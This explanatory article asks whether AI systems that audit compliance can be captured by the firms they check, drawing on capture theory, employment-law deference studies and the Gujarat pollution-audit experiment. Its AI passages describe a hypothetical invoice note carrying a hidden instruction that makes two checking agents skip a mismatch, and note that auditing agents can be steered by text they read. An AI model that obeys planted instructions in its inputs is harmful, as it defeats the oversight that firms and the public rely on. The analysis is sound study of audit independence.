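# Can AI systems that audit compliance be captured by the firms they check?

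## What it means for a checker to be captured

A compliance audit examines whether an organisation meets a rule, which may come from a statute, a technical standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. The audited firm often chooses and pays the auditor and supplies the records the auditor reads. Researchers in economics, accounting and the sociology of law have studied for decades how much these ties distort audit results, a distortion usually called capture. Software now does part of the checking, including AI systems that collect and judge evidence with little human supervision. Whether firms can capture those systems too is a newer question, with much less evidence.

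*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company whose purchasing department uses an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools) to process suppliers' invoices. The agent checks that each invoice, the purchase order and the record of goods received all agree, and flags any mismatch. The company's internal audit team then runs a second agent, which repeats the matching and looks for exceptions that the first one missed. This second agent is an AI auditor, meaning an AI system that gathers or judges evidence on whether a firm, or another AI system, meets a rule or standard. Audit departments do now use agents to test every transaction, where people used to test samples.

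The company has a real audit team and a separate program, but both agents run on the same family of AI model, and the second reads logs that someone with server access could have rewritten. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate this arrangement as no more independent than an agent reporting on itself.

### Audits and the parties to them

*Audit*, a glossary page from the European Union's rail agency (ERA), reproduces the quality standard ISO 9000:2015's definition of an audit as a systematic, documented process in which someone gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets stated criteria. Under this definition, auditors must not be responsible for what they audit.

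An audit also serves people who rely on its verdict. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Shareholders needed a way to hold the professional managers who ran large companies to account. Today the people who rely on an audit may be investors, customers, a regulator or a court, and they can rarely repeat the audit themselves.

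ANSI, the American standards body, sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation uses its own staff or consultants to check itself for its own purposes, as in the purchasing example. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a manufacturer inspects the quality controls of a company that makes its components. In a third-party audit, the checker is an outside body with no direct relationship to customer or supplier, such as a certification body or a regulator, and the audit often ends in a certificate.

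These labels describe the checker's position relative to the firm, but not who pays for the check. A manufacturer that inspects its supplier has its own reason to look carefully, because a bad component will hurt it. A third-party auditor may have no such reason, and Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the audited organisation pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. AI researchers use the word "audit" even more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, so some of this looseness is probably because the field is young.

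### Three accounts of capture

A checker is captured when its verdicts systematically favour the firm it checks because of that firm's influence. This can happen without bribery or intent. Three bodies of research explain how capture could happen, but they disagree about what has to go wrong.

The economic account of capture concerns government regulators and goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, because firms want to use the state's power to coerce. An industry with political weight prefers limits on entry, curbs on rival products or officially fixed prices to cash subsidies, which new firms would enter the industry to share. Voters rarely stop this because each loses too little to study the matter.

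As evidence, Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also pointed out that in the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned many of them, and tighter limits where railways ran short hauls, on which trucks competed with them best. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report a rival explanation, that thinly populated states would have had longer rail hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks, so the pattern fits regulation in the public interest about as well. They add that the deregulation of American airlines and trucking, which began only a few years after Stigler's article, is hard to reconcile with his theory.

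Depending on a client's fee can capture an auditor without any political influence. American law requires listed companies to have outside auditors examine their accounts, and the companies hire and pay those auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that accounting firms therefore have an incentive to avoid bad news for the managers who hire them. They doubt that most auditors slant their conclusions knowingly, and describe a process of "moral seduction" in which pressure builds gradually, each decision seems justified at the time, and auditors end up compromised without noticing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found experimentally that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they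 had clear incentives to be objective. The participants seem to have believed their own biased assessments.

If that is right, threats and disclosure rules will do less than one might hope, since auditors who believe they are being honest won't think they have anything to disclose. In 2000 the US securities regulator proposed to ban auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. After heavy lobbying, it only required companies to disclose the fees, and Moore and colleagues note that the new rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see the same danger for the most advanced AI models, because auditors who compete for contracts from the developers they assess may gradually begin to rubber-stamp those developers' work.

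In the sociolegal account, firms respond to a broadly worded law with policies, offices and reports, and regulators and judges gradually come to see those structures as what compliance looks like. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity. It can happen without anyone being corrupt or short of money. Audits are susceptible to it. Mökander summarises Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, which described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort.

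Studies of financial regulators before the 2008 crisis also describe capture without villains. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that they were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Kwak alleges no bribe, and he grants that the regulator had a respectable argument, since freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. He attributes the long run of such decisions to officials absorbing the outlook of the people they deal with. Officials also depend on what the industry tells them, and he cites the legal scholar Wendy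 Wagner on "information capture", in which interest groups flood an agency with complex material that it must by law consider.

### Effect, intent and ordinary error

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which regulation must move repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Requiring intent and action makes sense because an industry can also benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule serves the public and the industry alike. Carpenter and Moss think scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily.

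A definition by effect drops the test of intent because intent is often missing or impossible to find. The auditors whom Moore and colleagues describe do not know that they are biased. A software vendor that loosens an alert setting until its customers stop complaining may want only fewer complaints. The definition still requires that the bias in the verdicts come from the firm's influence, so the bias should shrink when someone removes that influence. Researchers can test this, at least in principle, by sending a separate party to repeat the auditor's measurement (a backcheck), or by changing who picks the auditor and seeing whether the verdicts change.

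Ordinary error does not meet that requirement. An agent that misreads one invoice in fifty at random will flag some good invoices and pass some bad ones. A checker can even be lenient across the board because it was badly made, without any firm having influenced it. In the purchasing example, suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice note that makes both agents skip a mismatch. The supplier has evaded the check, but the company loses money and has not captured the checker. If the purchasing staff instead rewrite the exception log every month before the second agent reads it, that is capture, even though the missed exceptions may look the same from outside.

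Random errors can turn into capture, though, without anyone planning it. A firm will complain about a false alarm but has every reason to keep quiet about an undeserved pass. If the vendor corrects only the mistakes that customers report, the remaining errors will increasingly favor the customers.

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but leave the public better off than with none, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. An audit can move from weak to strong capture rather easily, because people relax when they see a pass. Mökander notes that safety audits sometimes become box-ticking, and that the false sense of security can make accidents more likely.

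### Why software is not exempt

Programs are immune to some forms of capture, but not necessarily all. A program has no salary, can't be offered a job at the firm it checks and has no friends there. Moral seduction and the pull of a regulator's social circle both act on human minds. A plain script that compares three numbers on an invoice is probably harder to sway than the clerk it replaces.

Even Stigler located capture in a regulator's political support, not inside the checker, where the objection looks for it. In a passage that Carrigan and Coglianese quote, he said that criticising commissioners for favouring the railways they regulated was useless, and that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support. An AI auditor also depends on outside support. A company sells it and would like the contract renewed, someone configures it, and someone decides which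 records it will read. Information capture works on any reader, human or not, that cannot check what it receives. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that even an independent organisation's auditing agent may not be independent, because it runs on the audited firm's computers, holds the firm's login credentials, or takes in text that can steer it.

Consistency is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it can make bias harder to detect. A human auditor who favors a client will do so unevenly, and a colleague may notice. If a program's default threshold is too generous, every customer who keeps it benefits by the same amount every time.

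### Five points of influence

A firm can influence a check at five points.

1. Who appoints and pays the checker: a firm that can replace its auditor can replace a strict one, and a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat took that choice away from the plants.
2. Who sets the rules and thresholds: the firm, or a vendor keen to keep the firm's custom, may decide how large a discrepancy must be before the software reports it.
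3. Who supplies the evidence: a checker that sees only what the firm hands over can be accurate about the records and wrong about the firm.
4. What components make up the checker: if the firm's choice of AI model also becomes the auditor's, the two will tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which statisticians call correlated errors.
5. Who decides what a pass means in law: a certificate is worth far more to a firm when a court or a statute treats it as proof of compliance, and firms can litigate and lobby for that treatment.

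Closing one of these routes does not close the others. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales, which roughly match the first, third and fourth entries in the list, and take the lowest as the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores zero if it runs the audited firm's own model on the firm's self-reported logs. The rule is severe, and they concede that it assumes a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another. Their scheme does not cover thresholds or legal effect. They also acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

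### The firm's own tool and the check on the firm

Automated compliance is software that does a firm's own compliance work, such as monitoring, documentation and reporting. The first agent in the purchasing department is an example, since it catches mismatched invoices before the company pays them. A firm may tune such a tool freely because the firm is the one harmed if a setting lets errors through. An AI auditor, however, produces a verdict for people who did not do the work and intend to rely on it, so a firm that can tune the auditor has a way to influence the verdict.

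The same product can be both automated compliance and an audit, because the technical job is nearly identical. The software reads records, compares them with a rule and lists the gaps. The difference is in how people use the list. In the simplest arrangement that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider, a single agent issues a monthly "controls attestation" of its own exceptions. While only the purchasing manager uses that document, it is automated compliance. Once a board, a customer or an outside auditor accepts it instead of checking for themselves, it becomes the audit, even though the software hasn't changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander believe that most compliance dashboards offer no more than this today. The overlap is wider where a vendor's software both gathers a firm's evidence and helps prepare the report that an outside auditor signs. The 2026 allegations against Delve, a seller of AI compliance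 software, concern this kind of arrangement.

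## Workplace discrimination law: how courts came to accept company procedures as compliance

The best evidence that people will accept a firm's own compliance work instead of checking it comes from American employment law. In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned a finding that a hospital had dismissed a man because of his race. One of its reasons was that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure to contest his dismissal. The personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless". The court also did not question the hospital's claim that it dismissed him as part of a round of job cuts, although nobody else lost a job.

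*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites this case, *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital*, as an example of judicial deference. In the paper, the term means that a court infers compliance from the presence of a structure, such as a grievance procedure, without examining whether it works. Lawyers more often use “deference” for the respect courts give government agencies, as in the Citibank case, but here the judge gives that respect to the employer's own arrangements.

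### From a vague statute to a judge's inference

Lauren Edelman studied how courts came to reason this way. She described how employers responded to civil rights law in a 1992 article, extended the argument to the courts in a 1999 article with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, and gave the full theory in her book *Working Law* (2016). Edelman calls the law regulating organisations endogenous because it takes part of its meaning from those same organisations, rather than acting on them entirely from outside.

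The process starts with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but does not define discrimination. Krieger and colleagues point out that no federal statute on employment discrimination explicitly requires an employer to set up any particular structure. An employer who wanted to comply in 1965 therefore had to guess what compliance required.

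Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* describes how active federal enforcement in the 1970s, together with uncertainty about what the law required, led employers to hire specialists to design antidiscrimination programmes. Many of these programmes imitated the legal system, with written rules, hearings and appeals. Edelman called such structures symbolic because they signal attention to the law. Symbolic compliance means policies, offices or reports that display obedience to a law whether or not they change conduct. A symbolic structure may work well, but an outsider can't tell that from the display, and a cheap version may earn as much credit as an expensive one.

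The structures then spread from one employer to the next. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger traced this spread for the grievance procedure, which personnel professionals promoted as a sensible way to comply. Employers adopted it to cut costs and look compliant, and courts later began to count it in employers' favour. The researchers called the professionals' original claim a "rational myth", which became true partly because so many employers had already acted on it.

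Managers who ran the new offices also changed what the law was about, which Edelman called managerialization. A diversity programme might count dress style as a form of diversity alongside race, or treat racism as a personality clash. Kelly and Dobbin place one such change in the 1980s, after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. The programmes that enforcement pressure had created survived, and the specialists who ran them recast affirmative action as diversity management.

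Lawyers reassured employers that compliance structures would protect them from liability, and employers' lawyers then made the same argument to judges. Some employees' lawyers seem to have believed it too. A lawyer may tell a woman who never filed an internal complaint that her harassment case is weak, and if she drops it, no judge will consider whether the complaint procedure was effective.

Judges were receptive to the idea that company procedures show compliance, partly because most federal judges have held leading posts in organisations and have represented large ones as clients. Since at least the 1970s, courts have also presumed that discrimination is a rare lapse in business. In *Furnco Construction Company v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court reasoned that people in business seldom act without a reason. If a court assumes that only irrational employers discriminate, formal procedures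 count as evidence of innocence because they make an employer look rational.

Employers as a group changed what judges regard as a sign of fairness, mostly without planning to. This differs from the capture that threatens a hired auditor, since an employer can't choose or pay its judge. Because the influence is collective, nobody can test the theory directly by removing that influence and seeing whether the verdicts change.

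### Coding 1,024 court opinions

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. The 2015 article uses the same data. The researchers searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions under Title VII, the age discrimination and equal pay laws, and two older civil rights statutes. They found 34,578 opinions from district courts, which try cases, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put each set in date order and took every fiftieth opinion. If an opinion did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim, they used the next one that did.

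They left out the Supreme Court because its few rulings change the outcome of later cases. They also left out disability cases, because the employer's duty to accommodate an employee made deference hard to score consistently. Westlaw tries to include unpublished decisions too, so the sample probably represents federal opinions well, though not discrimination complaints, since most of those end before a judge writes anything.

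Law students with at least 100 hours of training read every opinion and coded how the judge treated 45 types of structure. Some were explicit compliance structures such as antidiscrimination policies. Others were ordinary personnel rules, such as employee handbooks and progressive discipline (a fixed series of warnings before dismissal), or business practices such as a plan for job cuts. The coding had three stages:

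- Reference: the judge mentioned the structure.
- Relevance: the judge treated it as bearing on whether discrimination had occurred.
- Deference: the judge used it to infer that there was no discrimination, without scrutinising its adequacy or in spite of strong evidence that it was inadequate.

In *Grubb* the court never raised the question of adequacy. Coders also counted an opinion as deferential when the judge paid only lip service to the question, calling a procedure adequate while reciting facts that suggested it was not. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer had used a formal rating system to choose whom to lay off. The plaintiff gave examples of white colleagues in similar positions who had fared better under it. The employer had also gone back and changed the system and ranked the plaintiff much too low on one criterion. The court dismissed all of this as irrelevant. Identifying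 lip service takes judgment, so two coders had to find it independently. Krieger and colleagues got very similar results when they left those cases out.

A judge can rely on a company's procedure even after admitting that it is defective. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment first to that same supervisor, and it did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both defects but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

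Judges who looked more closely at a company's rules and how it applied them sometimes found evidence of discrimination. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company said that its rule against nepotism had kept it from promoting a woman whose husband also worked there. The court read the rule and found that her promotion would not have broken it, and that the company had often failed to apply it to men whose wives worked there. The court ruled for her.

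The coding scheme did not count a judge as deferring if the judge took even a minimal look at a structure's adequacy, so the figures are more likely to understate deference than to exaggerate it. But the coders did not try to establish whether the employer had discriminated, so a deferential opinion may still reach the right result.

### How much deference grew

Edelman and colleagues used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the chance of a judge deferring to a structure varied with the year and the features of the case. They concluded that deference had increased over the period. Each observation was one structure, and one opinion can discuss several.

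According to Krieger and colleagues, the share of district court opinions with at least one instance of deference was between 20 and 30 percent in the 1970s and 1980s and over 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Deference was therefore already common in the district courts by the 1980s, and it grew moderately after that. The increase was larger in the circuit courts, but the starting figure of zero must rest on few opinions, because only about a third of the sample comes from those courts and the average opinion dates from 1990.

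Some of the growth may also have come from employers having more policies to cite. That fits Edelman's theory, in which company structures spread first and judges then defer to them. But it means a rising count of deference alone can't show that judges became less careful with any given policy.

### Unobservable intent and weaker plaintiffs

The theory also predicts that deference should be most common in disparate treatment cases. In these cases, the employee claims that the employer treated her worse because of, for example, her sex, and the judge must decide what the employer intended. Nobody can observe intent, and employers rarely state it, so the judge has to infer it from circumstances. Judges can easily draw inferences from a formal evaluation system or a multi-person hiring panel.

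Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer to company procedures when the legal theory required them to rule on attributes of an organisation that they could not observe. Deference was more likely in disparate treatment cases than in hostile work environment cases, where an employee complains of harassment. This is a little surprising, because the Supreme Court made grievance procedures and antiharassment policies legally relevant to harassment claims in two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. But the sample ends in 1999, so the decisions had little time to affect it.

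Researchers also expected courts to defer more when the plaintiff had less power, and this prediction held too. An employer usually goes to court more often than any one employee and has more money and better records. A worker suing alone may have only her own account, while one backed by a government agency or a public interest group can obtain the complaint files and find people who used the grievance procedure without success.

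That result could have a more innocent explanation, though. American judges mostly decide the arguments the parties raise, so a judge may leave an employer's policy unexamined if a poorly represented plaintiff never challenges it. The employer benefits either way, but in such a case better lawyers would help more than warning judges about their assumptions.

### Deference and the outcome of cases

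Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. After Krieger and colleagues adjusted for the plaintiff, the court, the type of claim and the year, the odds of such a win were about two-thirds lower for each structure the judge deferred to without examining it. The odds were about 70 percent lower when the judge examined a structure and found it adequate, so deference was associated with nearly as large an advantage for the employer as approval after scrutiny. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

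Some judges may have decided for the employer first and then mentioned its policies to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, since they see only written opinions, but they doubt that it explains the whole association. Adjusting for the judges' politics left the association unchanged, and it also appeared when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was just as strong in 450 rulings on employers' requests to end disparate treatment cases without a trial. A judge may not draw inferences against the employee at that point, and using a policy as evidence of fairness is such an inference. They think it unlikely that trial judges, who risk reversal on appeal, would knowingly break the rule so often, and conclude that many did not realise they were drawing an inference.

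Neither check accounts for the strength of the employee's evidence, and nor do the statistical controls, which cover the type of claim and the plaintiff's backing. When nothing else in a case suggests discrimination, a judge has less reason to examine the employer's procedures, and the employee will probably lose anyway. Weak cases could therefore lead to both deference and a loss for the employee, so two-thirds is probably too high an estimate of deference's own effect.

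Liberal judges generally favoured employees more than conservative judges did, but the association between deference to company structures and defeat for the employee was stronger in liberal judges' opinions. In the model, each additional structure a judge deferred to was associated with odds of an employee winning that were about 80 percent lower before a clearly liberal judge and about 50 percent lower before a clearly conservative one. Krieger and colleagues suggest that the appearance of due process may impress liberal judges more. They also cite experiments by Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in which white people and men rated hypothetical companies with diversity structures as fair to minorities and women even after reading facts to the contrary. This is much closer to the honest bias of the auditors whom Moore and colleagues studied than to a deal between judges and employers.

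Krieger and colleagues argue that the direction of cause matters less than it might seem, because whatever the judge's actual reasoning, other employers and their lawyers learn from the opinion that a policy that does little may still protect them in court.

### Which measures changed the workforce

If the procedures worked, judges' deference to them would do little harm, because a judge who assumed that a grievance procedure prevents discrimination would usually be right. Edelman's argument therefore needs evidence that many of the procedures are ineffective.

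Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, ran the first systematic test. They obtained the yearly reports that larger American employers must file with the federal government on the race and sex of workers in each job category, and asked personnel managers at the same workplaces when they had introduced each of seven diversity measures. The data covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They compared each workplace with itself before and after a measure, which removes any fixed difference between, say, a progressive employer and a reluctant one. They also adjusted for national trends and changes in the local labour market.

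The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a measure. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
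| Diversity ratings of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The measures in the first three rows, which give a particular person or group responsibility for results, helped most consistently. Training and ratings, which aim to change how individual managers think, did little or made matters worse. Kalev and colleagues found that training, ratings, networking and mentoring each worked somewhat better for at least one group when someone was also responsible for progress. Yet by 2002, more of the workplaces had diversity training (39 percent) than a diversity committee (19 percent) or full-time diversity staff (11 percent).

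Even the good results were small in absolute terms. The 27 percent rise for black women after an employer set up a diversity committee corresponds to an increase from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of managers. Employers also chose when to adopt these measures, and one that set up a committee may have been about to promote more women anyway. Kalev and colleagues checked for this by comparing only employers that eventually adopted the measures and by testing for changes in the years just before adoption, and the results barely changed.

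The study only partly matches the court data because it measures who becomes a manager, not whether an employer discriminated against a particular person. Its seven measures are also mostly different from the grievance procedures and discipline policies on which judges relied. A less noticed result, on formal personnel policies, is closer to what judges considered. Kalev and colleagues counted each workplace's policies, including guidelines for hiring, promotion and dismissal, job descriptions and performance evaluations. Each additional policy went with about 1.5 percent lower odds that a manager was a black woman or a black man, and with no significant change for white women. Judges took rules of this sort as signs of fairness, but in these workplaces they did not bring more of the people the law protects into management.

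Outside enforcement had clearer effects. After a workplace faced its first discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15 percent for white women and by 3 to 5 percent for black women and black men. After a federal compliance review, in which officials examine a government contractor's employment record, they rose by about 8 percent for white women and for black men. Holding a government contract, which subjects an employer to affirmative action rules, brought no increase by itself, so being inspected seems to have mattered more than being bound by the rules. If so, judicial deference does harm beyond the individual case, because it makes lawsuits easier for employers to defend against and so weakens one of the few pressures that worked.

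### Replies to *Working Law*

*Law & Social Inquiry* published a symposium on Edelman's book in 2019. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) accepts that her theory explains why civil rights law may do little to reduce inequality at work, but argues that the way managers handle law does not always harm race and gender equality. The paper argues that it usually does, because the logic of market capitalism and of liberal legality (roughly, a legal order built on individual claims and formal equality) pushes it that way, and that the same forces block reforms that might stop judges from deferring to company procedures.

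The workforce data support the first half of that reply. Diversity committees are a purely managerial device that no federal statute requires, yet they had some of the largest effects in the study. A structure's effect seems to depend on whether it gives someone the job of changing an outcome that others can count. This also partly answers a question from another contribution, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), about when symbolic structures might be effective.

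In the same essay, Krieger and colleagues also consider whether legal reform could limit organisations' effect on the law, but the prospects are less encouraging. They urge judges to examine the quality of a procedure before relying on it, but acknowledge that judges would need time, motivation and information to correct a first impression. Trial judges are often short of time, and the employer holds most of the information. Requiring employers to produce records of how many people used the grievance procedure and what happened to them would probably do more than advising judges to be careful.

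### Privacy law

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy statutes leave similar gaps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires companies to build in data protection "by design" without specifying how. In Waldman's account, privacy officers, outside lawyers and technology vendors fill the gaps with training sessions, impact assessments, audits and paper trails, which people mistake for compliance with the law.

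Vendors play a larger part in Waldman's account than in Edelman's. A company can buy a compliance product whose engineers have already decided what the law requires, and every customer then gets the same interpretation. Waldman drew mainly on interviews and documents from the privacy industry, which are good evidence of how professionals and vendors turn a vague rule into a checklist. He had no coded sample of court opinions like the one for employment law, so there is much less evidence that judges accept the checklist in privacy law than in employment law.

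## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what changed when plants no longer chose their auditor

Researchers can remove an auditor's dependence on the firm that hires it, but not employers' collective influence on judges. In 2009, a group of economists began a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, in which half of the plants could no longer choose or pay their auditor. A second team repeated some of the measurements, so the researchers could compare an auditor's report with the plant's actual pollution.

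### The audit market before the experiment

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded to the lawsuit by ordering outside audits of the plants likely to pollute most. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, also inspected plants itself, but it had too few staff for the roughly 20,000 it had to watch.

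Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the board had to recertify them every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other plants.

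None of these rules stopped a plant from seeking out a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (200 to 300 dollars), and plants that still chose their own auditor during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can hardly have been doing all the measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, on the grounds that the board was not following up on them.

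### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. The treatment plants faced four changes:

1. Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
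2. Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.
3. Backchecks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, at the same outlet or chimney and with the same methods, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not when one would happen.
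4. Accuracy pay: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors whose work they checked. Late in the second year, they also backchecked a sample of control plants without warning those plants' auditors.

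### False reports and real emissions

In the control group, which stayed under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas. They put 73 percent of plants in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The backchecks put only 19 percent in that band and found 59 percent over the limit.

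Honest readings could also cluster just under a limit, because plants might clean up exactly as much as the law demands, or industry might have won a limit that it could just meet. But then the backchecks would have clustered there too, and they did not. Auditors also reported too few very low readings, probably because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring a clean chimney. Some of the false reporting therefore came from skimping on the work, though the figures still kept the client within the limit.

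The next table covers all eight pollutants in the analysis. Its figures are approximate and come from the researchers' estimates for the final audit season.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors of control plants falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The treatment cut such reports by about 80 percent but did not end them. For particulate matter, auditors of treatment plants still placed 39 percent of readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

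About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had records of violations.

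Yet the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them started far above the limit. The board's penalties help to explain this, since honest reports changed plants' behaviour where the board was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

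Extra government inspections had a weaker effect on pollution, if any. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report by the same economists, gives preliminary results from a parallel trial that doubled inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The estimates for audits and inspections are too imprecise to prove that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

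### The same audit firms in both groups

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once: 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, which is useful because honest auditors might have volunteered for the new scheme while dishonest ones stayed out. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant to which the researchers had assigned it than at a plant that had hired it. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the effect within firms was, if anything, larger.

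This is the study's best evidence that incentives, rather than the character of particular auditors, produced the false reports. An incompetent firm would have been wrong in both groups. Higher pay also can't have made a firm more honest just by making it richer, because the extra money would have improved its work in both groups.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a firm could employ several teams and might have sent its more careful people to the plants where their work would be checked. Second, when the researchers measured accuracy directly, as the gap between audit and backcheck readings, the effect within firms was 0.15 standard deviations and not statistically significant. However, this estimate is imprecise because far fewer readings had a matching backcheck, and it is close to the statistically significant 0.21 found without restricting the comparison to the same firms.

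### Which change did the work

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers tested the four changes as one package, because 473 plants were too few to test each separately. The results don't show how much random assignment would achieve alone, or whether backchecks would have been enough if plants had still chosen their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work however often someone checks the audits. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip them. If pay rises without checks, an auditor can easily take the higher fee and still make up the numbers. Honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price.

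There is some separate evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as this pay began. The control group had no such jump. But the researchers did not randomise when the pay began, and they used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked, so this feedback may also have contributed to the jump.

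### What Gujarat kept

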